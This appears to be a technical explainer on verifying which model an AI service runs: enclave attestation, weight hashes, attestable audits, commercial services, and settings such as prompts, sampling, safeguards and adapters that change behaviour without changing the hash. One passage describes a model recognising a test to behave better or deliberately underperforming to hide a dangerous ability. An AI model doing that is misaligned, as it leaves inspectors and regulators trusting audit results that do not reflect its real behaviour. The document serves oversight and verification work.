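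Confidential mode slows a server only slightly if the operator sets it up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same server with the mode on and off. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The loss was larger on eight because more data had to cross the encrypted links. With poorly configured software, losses were 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that develops attestation tools, and they measured speed but not security. NVIDIA's tests of a larger model found losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload.

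Loading is also slower, because encrypted data reaches each GPU at only about 10 GB per second. At that rate, a 140 GB model takes about 14 seconds to reach a single GPU, plus any delay from dm-verity. This matters little for a service that loads its model once and then runs for days.

### Why outsiders need reproducible builds

A match proves little if the reference value comes only from the operator. An outsider has to reproduce the measurement independently from software that people can examine.

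To check an AMD enclave running Modelwrap, an outsider obtains the source code of the firmware, kernel and start-up files and compiles each of them. The outsider also computes the Merkle root from the public weights and writes it into the command line. A tool called sev-snp-measure then uses these components and the number of virtual processors to calculate the measurement that the hardware should report. If the result matches the measurement in the signed report, the outsider knows which source code and weights the machine started with.

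The result will match only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields the same bytes. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, because some compilers arrange their output differently from one run to the next and build scripts may fetch whichever version of a library is newest. Developers have to set these details in advance and publish them with the source code.

Imamura notes that outsiders can also compute a reference value when the finished program is public but its source isn't. They can then be sure which program is running, although finding out what it does is much harder. If neither is public, outsiders learn only that "something with this digest is running".

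Operators that want to keep their serving software secret can use another method, which Imamura adopts from earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues. An enclave compiles the secret source code and signs a report linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program. The build doesn't have to be reproducible, and outsiders never see the code. An inspector with confidential access can hash the code it reviewed and compare the result with the build report. However, the compiling enclave's own software has to be open to examination, because otherwise the customer is just trusting whoever supplied the enclave's reference value.

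AMD also lets a software publisher sign the expected measurement before launch. Relying parties can then accept any enclave whose measurement is signed with the publisher's key, instead of keeping a long list of measurements. This works well if an independent reviewer holds the key, but an operator who holds it can later sign different software and the check will still pass.

Even an open and reproducible serving stack usually depends on components that outsiders can't rebuild. Cohere says its software is open source and reproducibly built. Its AMD machines run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the hardware's launch measurement covers a layer of Azure firmware. That firmware runs a virtual TPM, which records the kernel, the command line and the operating system image. Customers can rebuild Cohere's software and check the virtual TPM's records, but they must trust that the Azure firmware kept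 those records accurately unless they can examine that firmware too. The GPU's firmware is also closed, and only NVIDIA provides its reference values.

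## How is the inspection result attached to the served model?

Suppose the attestation works, and the Brazilian customer knows the hash of the weights on the Singapore server. That hash is useful only if an inspection result includes the same hash. If CAISI's findings identified the model only as "DeepSeek V4 Pro", the host could run any version released under that name and provide a valid attestation report for it, and the customer wouldn't know whether anyone had tested that version.

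For an open model, the inspector can link its findings to the served model with little effort. It hashes the files it tests, adds the hash and the hashing procedure to its findings, and signs the document. The customer then compares the signed hash with the one from the server.

Closed models are harder because the developer may refuse to hand over the weights. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), the weights of the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and concerns about national security and misuse are further reasons to guard them. Tinfoil (2026) points out that even the size of the weights can be secret.

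Inspectors also have reason to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees them in advance could train the model on them, and questions about weapons or hacking may be sensitive in themselves. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes the usual dilemma, in which either the company sends its model to the inspector or the inspector sends its questions to the company. In the second case, the inspector never holds the weight file and so cannot hash it.

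An enclave can hold the developer's secret weights and the inspector's secret test, and run the test on the model using software that both parties have approved. Because the enclave has both files, it can also hash them and sign the hashes together with the result.

### From the audit to a signed receipt

Schnabl and colleagues turned this idea into a complete protocol for what they call attestable audits. The protocol uses up to three enclaves, one after another, each running publicly known software. Before sending anything to an enclave, the developer and the inspector check its attestation report and encrypt their files so that only that enclave can read them.

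1. **Conversion.** The developer sends the original weights to an enclave, which quantises them. The enclave hashes the original and the copy, signs the pair of hashes and publishes the signed pair in a transparency log. It returns the copy to the developer in encrypted form. Developers who don't need to convert the model skip this step.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends the copy to a new enclave, and the inspector sends the audit code and the test questions, which it has already agreed with a regulator. The enclave runs the test and obtains one overall result. It signs the hash of the model, the hash of the code and questions, and the result. It then publishes this statement in the log and shuts down.
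3. **Service.** A third enclave downloads the earlier statements and includes them in its own attestation report. The developer loads the model, and the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash is not the audited one. When a user sends a prompt, the enclave runs the model and signs the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result together. The user receives the answer with this signed receipt.

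If the service runs the converted copy, the statements fit together through its hash:

(h_original, h_copy) → (h_copy, h_test, result) → (h_copy, prompt, answer, result)

Anyone who holds all three can check the signatures and confirm that h_copy is the same throughout, without seeing the weights or the questions.

The enclave runs the model and the audit code in a sandbox, which keeps them from interfering with the software that hashes and signs. Without the sandbox, malicious code hidden in the test could forge the test's result. Limiting the output to one overall result also limits how much of the weights such code could leak.

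In the published protocol's pseudocode for the audit, the enclave signs only the two hashes and publishes the result separately, but the text of the paper has it sign the result as well. Implementers should follow the text, because if the result is unsigned, a developer could publish a better score next to two genuine hashes.

The hash of a secret test is of little use to the customer unless someone trustworthy has approved the test. A developer could write ten easy questions, run them in a genuine enclave and obtain a valid signature on a perfect score. The customer therefore depends on the regulator, which sees the code and the questions and can publish the hash of the version it approved.

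Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that, after the conversion step, a developer could serve the original model and rely on an audit of its smaller copy as a valid approximation. This calls for caution because Kaya's experiments showed that the two can differ in their safeguards, even though the signed pair of hashes proves that the copy came from the original.

The receipt lets a customer prove to someone else where an answer came from, which a checked connection alone can't do. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose operator could show in court after an accident that the model driving it had passed an audit. They also start each user's session in a fresh enclave with empty memory, so nothing from one session can affect the next. However, the receipt has no separate entry for the system prompt or sampling settings, which may differ between the audit and the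 service.

All of this depends on trusting the maker of the enclave hardware. To rely less on any one maker, the parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers, and each relying party could accept the report it trusts most. This would weaken secrecy, because every machine used would hold both the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

### A slow prototype

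Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They quantised the model to 4 bits to fit it into the available memory, then ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; XSum, which tests summarising; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers.

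They ran the same prompts in three setups without an enclave: on the same number of processor cores, on a machine with the same hourly price, and on a GPU that held the model at 16-bit precision. Speed and price refer to tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

| | Enclave | Same cores | Same hourly price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
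| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Most of the enclave's extra cost comes from running the model on an ordinary processor, since Nitro Enclaves couldn't use a GPU. The enclave itself roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine.

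The accuracy scores show why an audit result needs a hash as well as a model's name. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between the GPU and the other setups to numerical precision and how much text the model could take in at once, and the smaller differences among the other three to randomness in how the model picks words. A signed score of 51.4% therefore applies to a particular 4-bit file run under particular settings, and someone who looked up "Llama-3.1-8B" would find a higher score elsewhere.

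### Moving the audit to a GPU

Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves with GPUs would cut the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary GPU inference. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built such a system with an Intel enclave and an NVIDIA H100, which has enough memory to run Llama-3.1-8B unquantised. They timed each task inside the enclave with and without the additional hashing and signing.

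| Task with Llama-3.1-8B | Without proof | With proof |
|---|---|---|
| Quantising the model | 774 s | 813 s |
| Running the MMLU test | 464 s | 476 s |
| Answering one prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |
| A session of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s |

The proof adds less than 3% to the running time of the MMLU audit, but a single answer takes three times as long with a proof as without one. The delay is about 29 seconds for either one prompt or a session of 50, because the system spends nearly all of it hashing the 15 GB model. Producing the signed reports took less than a second. A service that hashes the weights once at startup, as Duddu and He do, avoids most of this delay. These comparisons exclude the slowdown from the enclave itself, because the system ran in one both with and without the proof.

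The signed statements also cover more than those of Schnabl and colleagues. The audit statement includes a separate hash of the tokenizer and the GPU's attestation evidence, so the relying party can detect a swapped tokenizer or an unprotected GPU. Receipts contain hashes of the prompt and the answer instead of the text, so a customer can share a receipt without revealing the conversation, unless the prompt is short enough to guess. For longer conversations, the receipt also covers the history, because earlier messages influence the model's next answer.

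Chantasantitam and colleagues had to solve another problem for tests too large to fit in the enclave's memory. Those questions stay on a disk that the host controls, so the system hashes each record as it reads it. Since AI software often reads records in random order, it combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

H(test) = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

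Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h turns a record and its position into a number, and q is a very large prime. Including the position in h makes it possible to detect a host that supplies the right records in the wrong positions. Each record takes about 2.3 milliseconds, and the MMLU run took 8.8 minutes instead of 7.8 when the questions stayed on disk.

The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights and fitted on one GPU, while developers' most powerful models are far larger. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current enclave technology is typically unsuitable for models whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. It also reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign answers so that people can attribute them to a specific set of weights.

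### Certificates that state a property

A relying party may care less about an exact score than about whether the model meets a requirement. For example, a regulator might require a model to withstand 95% of the attacks in a prompt injection test, where someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Imamura proposes a certificate that would let the developer prove that the model meets such a requirement without revealing its weights.

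An auditing enclave reads the secret file, runs the tests and signs a statement. For a weight file, the core of the statement is:

(hash of the weights, test settings, verdict)

The auditing software is public, so the relying party can independently compute the reference value for the auditing enclave. It checks the signed statement against that value, then compares the hash in the certificate with the hash that the serving enclave reports. If a developer presents a certificate for a different model, the two hashes will not match.

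The test settings here are public, unlike the questions in Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, so relying parties can judge whether the test was suitable. The developer obtains the certificate once and can use it for every server that runs the same weights. The certificate needs no nonce because it concerns a finished calculation. The serving enclave's report shows what is running now. If the chip maker later withdraws its approval of the firmware on the auditing machine, the certificate becomes invalid and the developer has to repeat the audit.

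Imamura only outlines how this would work for a language model. Inside an Intel enclave, the prototype checks a short Python program for syntax errors and common security flaws. It produces a valid certificate but doesn't connect the certificate to a running service.

A developer could also run many audits and present only the favourable certificates, all of which would be genuine. Imamura proposes that relying parties specify in advance which tests and settings they require. This stops a developer from choosing an easier test, but not from repeating the required test until the model passes by chance, so the rules also need to cover repeated attempts.

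A transparency log helps only if unfavourable results reach it. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the enclave publishes its own result, so the developer can't simply withhold it. But the host controls the enclave's network connection and could cut that connection before the result is published. Their analysis excludes attacks that only block communication. An inspector could announce each audit beforehand, so that a missing result would at least raise questions.

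### Trials between real organisations

Developers and inspectors have to agree on what an auditing enclave will run before they can use it. In 2024, OpenMined tested this with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the pilot, which used an H100 GPU and an AMD enclave in Microsoft's cloud.

Each organisation provided mock files with the same structure as its real ones. A researcher used these to write the test program, and both organisations reviewed the program and signed their approval. The enclave then received the real files over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

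The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Nearly all of that time went into preparing the test and agreeing to it, while transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Participants found the security evidence too technical and asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser.

In the pilot, GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's confidential questions. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer of a closed model might not accept. Trask and colleagues left GPU clusters for later work, along with the risk that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model. They tested only the evaluation, so the pilot didn't show whether a customer could later confirm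 that a service used the same weights.

A second pilot used real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind let outside organisations test a closed Gemini model with confidential questions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report, identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The inspectors couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the model's responses.

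According to the technical report, an enclave alone doesn't provide this mutual secrecy, which also depends on procedures such as both sides approving the code. The pilot showed that a developer and outside inspectors can complete those procedures with a small commercial model. But Isaac and colleagues don't describe a way for Gemini's users to check that their answers come from the tested weights. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, so an inspector who suspected Google of tampering with the hardware would want a different host.

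### A well-bound audit can still be a poor one

Even a flawless link between a result and a set of weights doesn't improve the test that produced the result. In the ToxicChat trial, the 2.4% in the enclave's column means that an automatic classifier flagged 12 of 500 answers. If the classifier had missed half of the toxic answers, the enclave would still have signed the wrong figure. Imamura takes the quality of the audit tools as given and leaves each relying party to decide how much to trust a verdict.

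More troublingly, the model might recognise the test and behave better than usual, or hide a dangerous ability by deliberately performing badly. Schnabl and colleagues mention this problem but don't attempt to solve it. Hashes and signatures wouldn't reveal it, because the served model would have the same weights and hash as the inspected one, and every signature would be valid. The enclave can prevent the developer from seeing the questions and training on them, but the model has to read them to answer.

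Secrecy also makes a weak test harder to discover. Researchers can't examine confidential questions as they can a public benchmark, so they have to rely on the inspector and the regulator. Publishing the questions would allow criticism but also let developers train on them. An enclave doesn't remove this trade-off, but an inspector could publish the questions after retiring them and let others recompute the hash.

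The reply to these objections is that binding only establishes which model a result describes. This is still useful when the audit turns out to be poor. If a better test later finds a flaw in a snapshot, the snapshot's hash identifies the attested services running it. If a model with a good score gives a customer a dangerous answer, the customer can take the receipt to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

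## Which services attest their models today?

The Brazilian customer could use the signed receipts that Schnabl and colleagues designed to check which model answered, but the receipts exist only in prototypes. Several companies already run AI services with some form of attestation. Most attest the software on the server and disclose little about the weights. The exception is Tinfoil, which publishes a hash of the model files that outsiders can rebuild.

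Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the service that handles harder AI tasks for iPhones, iPads and Macs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service that runs the company's closed Gemini models for mobile devices. Cohere sells its Model Vault Encrypted to businesses. The table relies mainly on the companies' own descriptions.

| Service | Does attestation cover the weights? | Are reference values public? | Can outsiders rebuild them? | Does the user's software check automatically? |
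|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple protects them from tampering but describes no public weight hash | Yes, for code | No, but they can inspect the finished programs | Yes |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google mentions only programs | Partly | Google didn't offer this at launch | Yes, but it relies on Google's own check |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Cohere doesn't list them among the measured items | Yes, for software | Yes, according to Cohere | Yes |
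| Tinfoil | Yes | Yes | Yes, for public models | Client software can check every request |

Google's row describes the first release, from November 2025. The company planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, is missing from the table because the available evidence is second-hand. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, the security firm Trail of Bits audited the system and rated eight findings as high severity. Each reportedly allowed attestation to pass even though the measurement was incomplete. The post is hostile to this kind of service in general, and it doesn't establish whether Meta's attestation covers the weights.

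### Privacy came first

A large model can't work on an encrypted prompt, so a cloud service has to decrypt it somewhere. Apple wanted to do this without letting anyone else read the prompt, including its own staff. Its servers must use personal data only to answer the request and delete it afterwards. Administrators must not be able to get into the servers, and an attacker must not be able to single out one user's requests. Researchers must be able to verify all of this.

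Businesses have similar worries about cloud companies. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes customers who don't want a machine's administrators to see their data, and model developers who fear that the machine's owner will steal their weights. Enclaves suit both groups, but they don't by themselves show a customer which model is answering, because an enclave can keep a prompt private while running the wrong model.

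Such a customer needs more than a check that the server's software is on an approved list. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the usual rule for accepting a server program B as

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L,

where m(B) is the program's measurement and L is the transparency log. The rule accepts any program with a valid report and a logged measurement, whatever the program does.

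Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with two programs that process photographs, running on their own simulated servers. Both programs passed the check and returned identical images for all 27 test photographs. But one secretly kept about 48 KB of data per photograph, from which the researchers could almost perfectly reconstruct the small version it had processed. They don't claim that Apple does this. They were concerned with privacy, but the rule has the same weakness for model identity. If an operator logs one release with the inspected model and another with a cheaper one, the user's software will accept both.

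Privacy features can still make selective cheating harder. On Apple's service, an outside company relays each request and hides the user's internet address, and the software that distributes requests sees neither the prompt nor the user's identity. Apple therefore can't easily recognise inspectors and send only them to the genuine model. It could put a rule for recognising inspectors inside the attested program, which does see the prompt, but researchers might then find it.

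### Apple publishes its code but not its models

Apple records the measurements of all the code on its servers in a transparency log. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match a logged release. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices and identified the component that validates the servers' attestation. Apple promises to publish each release's programs within 90 days of logging it, or when the related software update comes out, if that is sooner. Devices may therefore accept a release before researchers can examine it.

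Apple says that the model files on its servers have the same protection against tampering as the code, but it promises to publish measurements only for the code. Requests identify the model by a name, such as "instruct_server_v1.base". Users can't determine the weights from this name any more than they can from "DeepSeek V4 Pro". Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders run a release on their own Mac, but these tools use demonstration models.

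Dittmar and colleagues therefore had to infer from the answers whether the model had changed during their tests, which ran from December 2025 to early March 2026. They repeated some questions and got the same results. This suggests the model stayed the same, although a few matching answers can't rule out a small change to the weights.

They also gave the model MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Schnabl and colleagues used. When they included five worked examples with each question, as Apple had done in 2024, the model scored below Apple's published result. The researchers suggest several explanations, such as different settings or a different version of the test. Apple's servers may also run a slightly different model from the one it benchmarked. Apple could settle this by publishing the hash of the benchmarked weights and having its servers report the hash of the weights they run.

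Apple has published some of its source code, but outsiders can't rebuild the programs from it and confirm that they match. Dittmar and colleagues found a case where the published code and the running software seem to differ. The published code verifies the signature on a token that shows the user may use the service, but the real server accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros. The flaw doesn't affect which model runs, but it shows that the published source is not reliable evidence of what the servers do.

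*OpenPcc* (2026) raises another objection, that Apple both operates the service and makes the chips used to attest it. This applies less to the part of the service Apple announced in June 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers in Google's data centres with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google security chips. For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple still decides which software its devices trust, and it planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

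### Google checks its own servers

Google publishes the hashes of its server programs in a public ledger before the programs handle any requests. But when a server starts, Google checks its attestation against internal reference values, and the user's phone relies on the result. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google hired the security firm NCC Group to conduct, explains how this works.

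1. The phone's software contains a public key and encrypts its data for whoever can use the matching private key.
2. A Google system called Keystore holds the private key. It decrypts data only for a server that presents a valid authorisation token.
3. Another Google system, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that this gives users strong protection against a rogue employee. It can't protect users against Google as a whole, because Google could make Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server. The researchers consider this limit unavoidable, since Google also designs the chips that run Gemini and could build a leak into them.

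Their review concerned the privacy of user data, for which protection against insiders is valuable. But a relying party that wants to know whether Google serves the inspected version of Gemini has to consider that Google itself might make a false claim. Google could authorise a server with different weights, just as it could authorise one that leaks data. The switch might not show up in the public ledger, because the program that loads the weights could stay the same.

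### What business customers can check

Cohere gives outsiders more to check, because it publishes its policies and says outsiders can rebuild its software from source. Its list of measured items includes the firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver. The workload may include the weights, but Cohere doesn't say so, and a customer would have to check the source code.

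Every answer from Cohere's service comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check. The certificate covers the policy, hardware and software. It is weaker evidence than the receipts in Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, which also identify the weights, prompt and answer. Cohere's *Security Model* also notes that some information stays visible outside the enclave, including which model the customer calls.

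Tinfoil designed its check for the Brazilian customer's problem. Tinfoil says it wanted to rule out hosts that silently serve a quantised model, or one that accepts less text when traffic is heavy. Customers can rebuild Modelwrap's root hash for a public model, so a matching hash in CAISI's findings would connect CAISI's DeepSeek test to a server that uses Modelwrap.

### Can the public check a leading closed model?

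As of October 2026, none of the documents described in this section contains both a weight hash and an attestation report to compare it against for a public service running a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Such a service may still exist. Tinfoil said in a post updated in June 2026 that it had seen no other provider offer a guarantee like its own, but Tinfoil sells that guarantee.

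Anthropic has at least worked on the design of such systems. With the AI security company Pattern Labs, it wrote *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which sets out principles for running closed models in enclaves. A system can protect the user's data, the developer's weights or both. If the GPU has no protection of its own, the operator can protect it by attaching it to the main processor's enclave.

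Under these two kinds of protection, the developer must be able to confirm which program has access to its weights, but the equivalent check for users is optional. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the user check beneficial and note that users have to trust the developer without it. Even a user who confirms that the program is a genuine inference system may not learn which weights it has loaded.

For models with dangerous capabilities, the paper also suggests keeping the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that even the developer has no direct access. In that case, an inspector couldn't receive a copy to hash, so an enclave would have to produce the weight hash.

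The 2025 paper sets out principles and doesn't announce a service. The clearest later step is Anthropic's commitment, mentioned in the AViD workshop summary, to develop a prototype of "provable inference". Provable inference would tie answers to specific weights, which the paper didn't require.

OPAQUE, a company that runs AI in enclaves, has since created an open standard for protecting weights, called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for developers whose customers want to run a closed model on their own machines. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the model stays encrypted until the customer's server proves that it meets conditions the developer has signed. A key service sends the server a fresh challenge, checks the resulting attestation, and encrypts the model's key so that only that server can use it.

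OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The standard is still a developer preview, and its 91 public tests use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The manifest also serves the developer, who learns from it where the weights are running. A member of the public using the customer's service would need separate evidence, such as a weight hash in the server's attestation report.

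### The running cost

Lost speed doesn't explain why so few services attest their weights. In tests published in July 2026, NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on its HGX B300 hardware with protection on and off. NVIDIA advertises that the model runs at up to 98% of its unprotected speed with protection on, but the result depends on the workload.

With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, throughput fell by 2.0% when the server handled four requests at once and by 7.5% when it handled 128. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it fell by between 1.0% and 3.6%. At the largest loss, 7.5%, an operator would need about 8% more machine time for the same output. NVIDIA says that encryption adds a delay each time the processor sends work to the GPU, so many small tasks slow down more than a few large ones. NVIDIA also recorded how long users wait for the first token, but its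 results table omits this.

Asad and Grunseid measured losses of about 1.5% and 3% on a different model, which is within NVIDIA's range. Their figures are only a partly independent check, because their employer makes attestation tools. Operators can't count on losses this low without careful setup. These losses come from running in an enclave at all. For a service that already runs in one, Tinfoil's method of covering the weights slows loading but not the answers.

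### Is there a legal duty to prove it?

Apple, Google, Cohere and Tinfoil present attestation as a product feature rather than compliance with a law. NVIDIA's list of resources on confidential computing includes the US health privacy law HIPAA and Article 32 of the EU's data protection regulation. Both concern the security of personal data, and an operator can comply with them while serving a model that nobody has audited.

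The companies' documents don't show whether any law or voluntary accord in force in October 2026 requires a developer to prove that its deployed model is the audited one. Besides requiring an audit, such a rule would have to make the auditor record the weight hash and the developer show that its servers load the same weights.

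## What can change the model's behaviour while the weight hash stays the same?

Even if a law required developers to prove that their servers load the audited weights, developers could still change the model's behaviour. Its answers also depend on the system prompt, the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning, the safety filters, any small additions to the weights, and the numerical details of the serving code. Developers can change all of these without altering the weight files, so the weight hash stays the same.

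Such changes can affect behaviour more than some changes to the weights do. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding assistant built on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. They ran it on programming tasks in nine configurations that an honest operator might use, and recorded behaviour such as how many calls it made and in what order it edited and tested code. They also tested three altered copies of the model: an official 4-bit copy, one with an edit meant to preserve its behaviour, and one with its refusals removed. Three of the honest configurations had median distances from the default configuration of between 4.6 and 13.5, compared with between 1.7 and 3.1 for the altered copies. Changes of reasoning mode were furthest from the default, while added system prompts and an 8-bit copy stayed close to it.

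This scale measures how the assistant works on code, which is a poor guide to its safety. The copy without refusals scores almost the same as normal, probably because programming tasks give a model little to refuse. An inspector therefore can't assume that a setting with a small effect on one kind of task is harmless on another.

### System prompts and reasoning effort

The model reads the system prompt and the user's message as one input, so one line added to the system prompt can influence every answer. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks that July, xAI again blamed instructions and code around the model rather than the model itself. Outsiders can read a published prompt, but they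 would need an attestation report containing the prompt's hash to know that the server uses it.

A prompt can also make a model's answers worse without the developer noticing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why users of its coding tool complained about worse answers in spring 2026. On April 16, after weeks of internal testing had found no problem, Anthropic added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

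Reasoning effort controls how much the model writes for itself before it answers. More reasoning usually gives better answers but takes longer. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on March 4 and restored it on April 7 after complaints. A bug introduced on March 26 also kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session idle for over an hour, which removed the record of why it had made its choices. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights stayed the same throughout. Effort can also change a published score. xAI's Grok 4.7 scores 46 or 42 on the same capability index, depending on the effort setting.

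Attesting Anthropic's servers might not have exposed any of these three changes, which were all in its products and did not affect the programming interface (API) that those products call. The coding tool set the effort level and sent it with each request. A server treats such settings as part of the customer's input, so a relying party needs a record of the complete request that reached the model, including anything the product added.

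### How sampling changes the odds

For each possible next token, the model computes a score *z*. The serving code turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. The temperature *T* controls how strongly it favours high scores:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Another setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens. The code adds tokens to a list, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then picks only from that list.

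Suppose a model responding to a harmful request has only two possible first words, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer, and the refusal word's score is 4 points higher.

| Temperature | Top-p | Chance of a compliant start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | off | 0.03% |
| 1 | off | 1.8% |
| 2 | off | 11.9% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0% |

In the last row, the refusal alone has a probability of 98.2%, which exceeds the threshold, so the code discards the other word. Real models sample from many thousands of tokens, but the example shows how an inspector could see no failures at one setting while users at another setting see them regularly.

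The seed is the number that starts the random choices. It doesn't change the probabilities, but an operator who controls the seed can generate many answers and return the one they prefer. At temperature 1 without top-p, 100 attempts would produce at least one compliant start 84% of the time. To prevent this, the measured software should draw the seed itself and release the first answer. Attestation can cover temperature and top-p as it covers a prompt, if the software applies the values it reports.

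### One model sold with two sets of safeguards

A safety filter is usually a separate model that examines requests or answers and then blocks, replaces or redirects them. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use alongside Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as "two configurations" of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable's additional safeguards prevent it from performing certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

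Their weight hashes should therefore be the same. If an inspector tested Fable 5.1 and published only the weight hash, a server running Mythos 5.1 would pass the check. The safeguards also affect ordinary work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the release, reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Anthropic reportedly attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

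The previous pair worked in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards pass requests on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, reports that Anthropic describes these safeguards as runtime configuration, separate from the weights. When a request is redirected, a valid report on Fable's weights describes a model that didn't write the answer, so the inspector also has to test the fallback model. paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

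Users can't always tell when a safeguard has taken effect. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes a covert measure in Fable 5 that makes the model less useful when it detects someone trying to build a competing frontier model. The measure doesn't switch to another model or notify the user. Developers may have good reasons to hide such a measure, but relying parties need an inspector who knows about it and can confirm that the inspected service also had it.

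An attestation can cover a filter that runs inside the enclave. In Duddu and He's design, a monitor rewrites passages of the model's answer that contain sensitive information before anyone sees them. The measurement then has to include the monitor's code, and if the monitor is itself a model, it needs its own weight hash. The threshold at which the monitor acts also matters, because the monitor does nothing if that threshold is never reached. The attestation does not cover a filter that the operator runs on another machine before requests reach the enclave.

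### Adapters and activation edits

An adapter can retrain a model without changing its main weight file. In the common LoRA method, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product the software adds to a large weight matrix *W*:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 (the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*) needs only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The serving software can keep the adapter separate and add it while the model runs, whereas merging it into the weights would change their hash. The software can also use a different adapter for each request.

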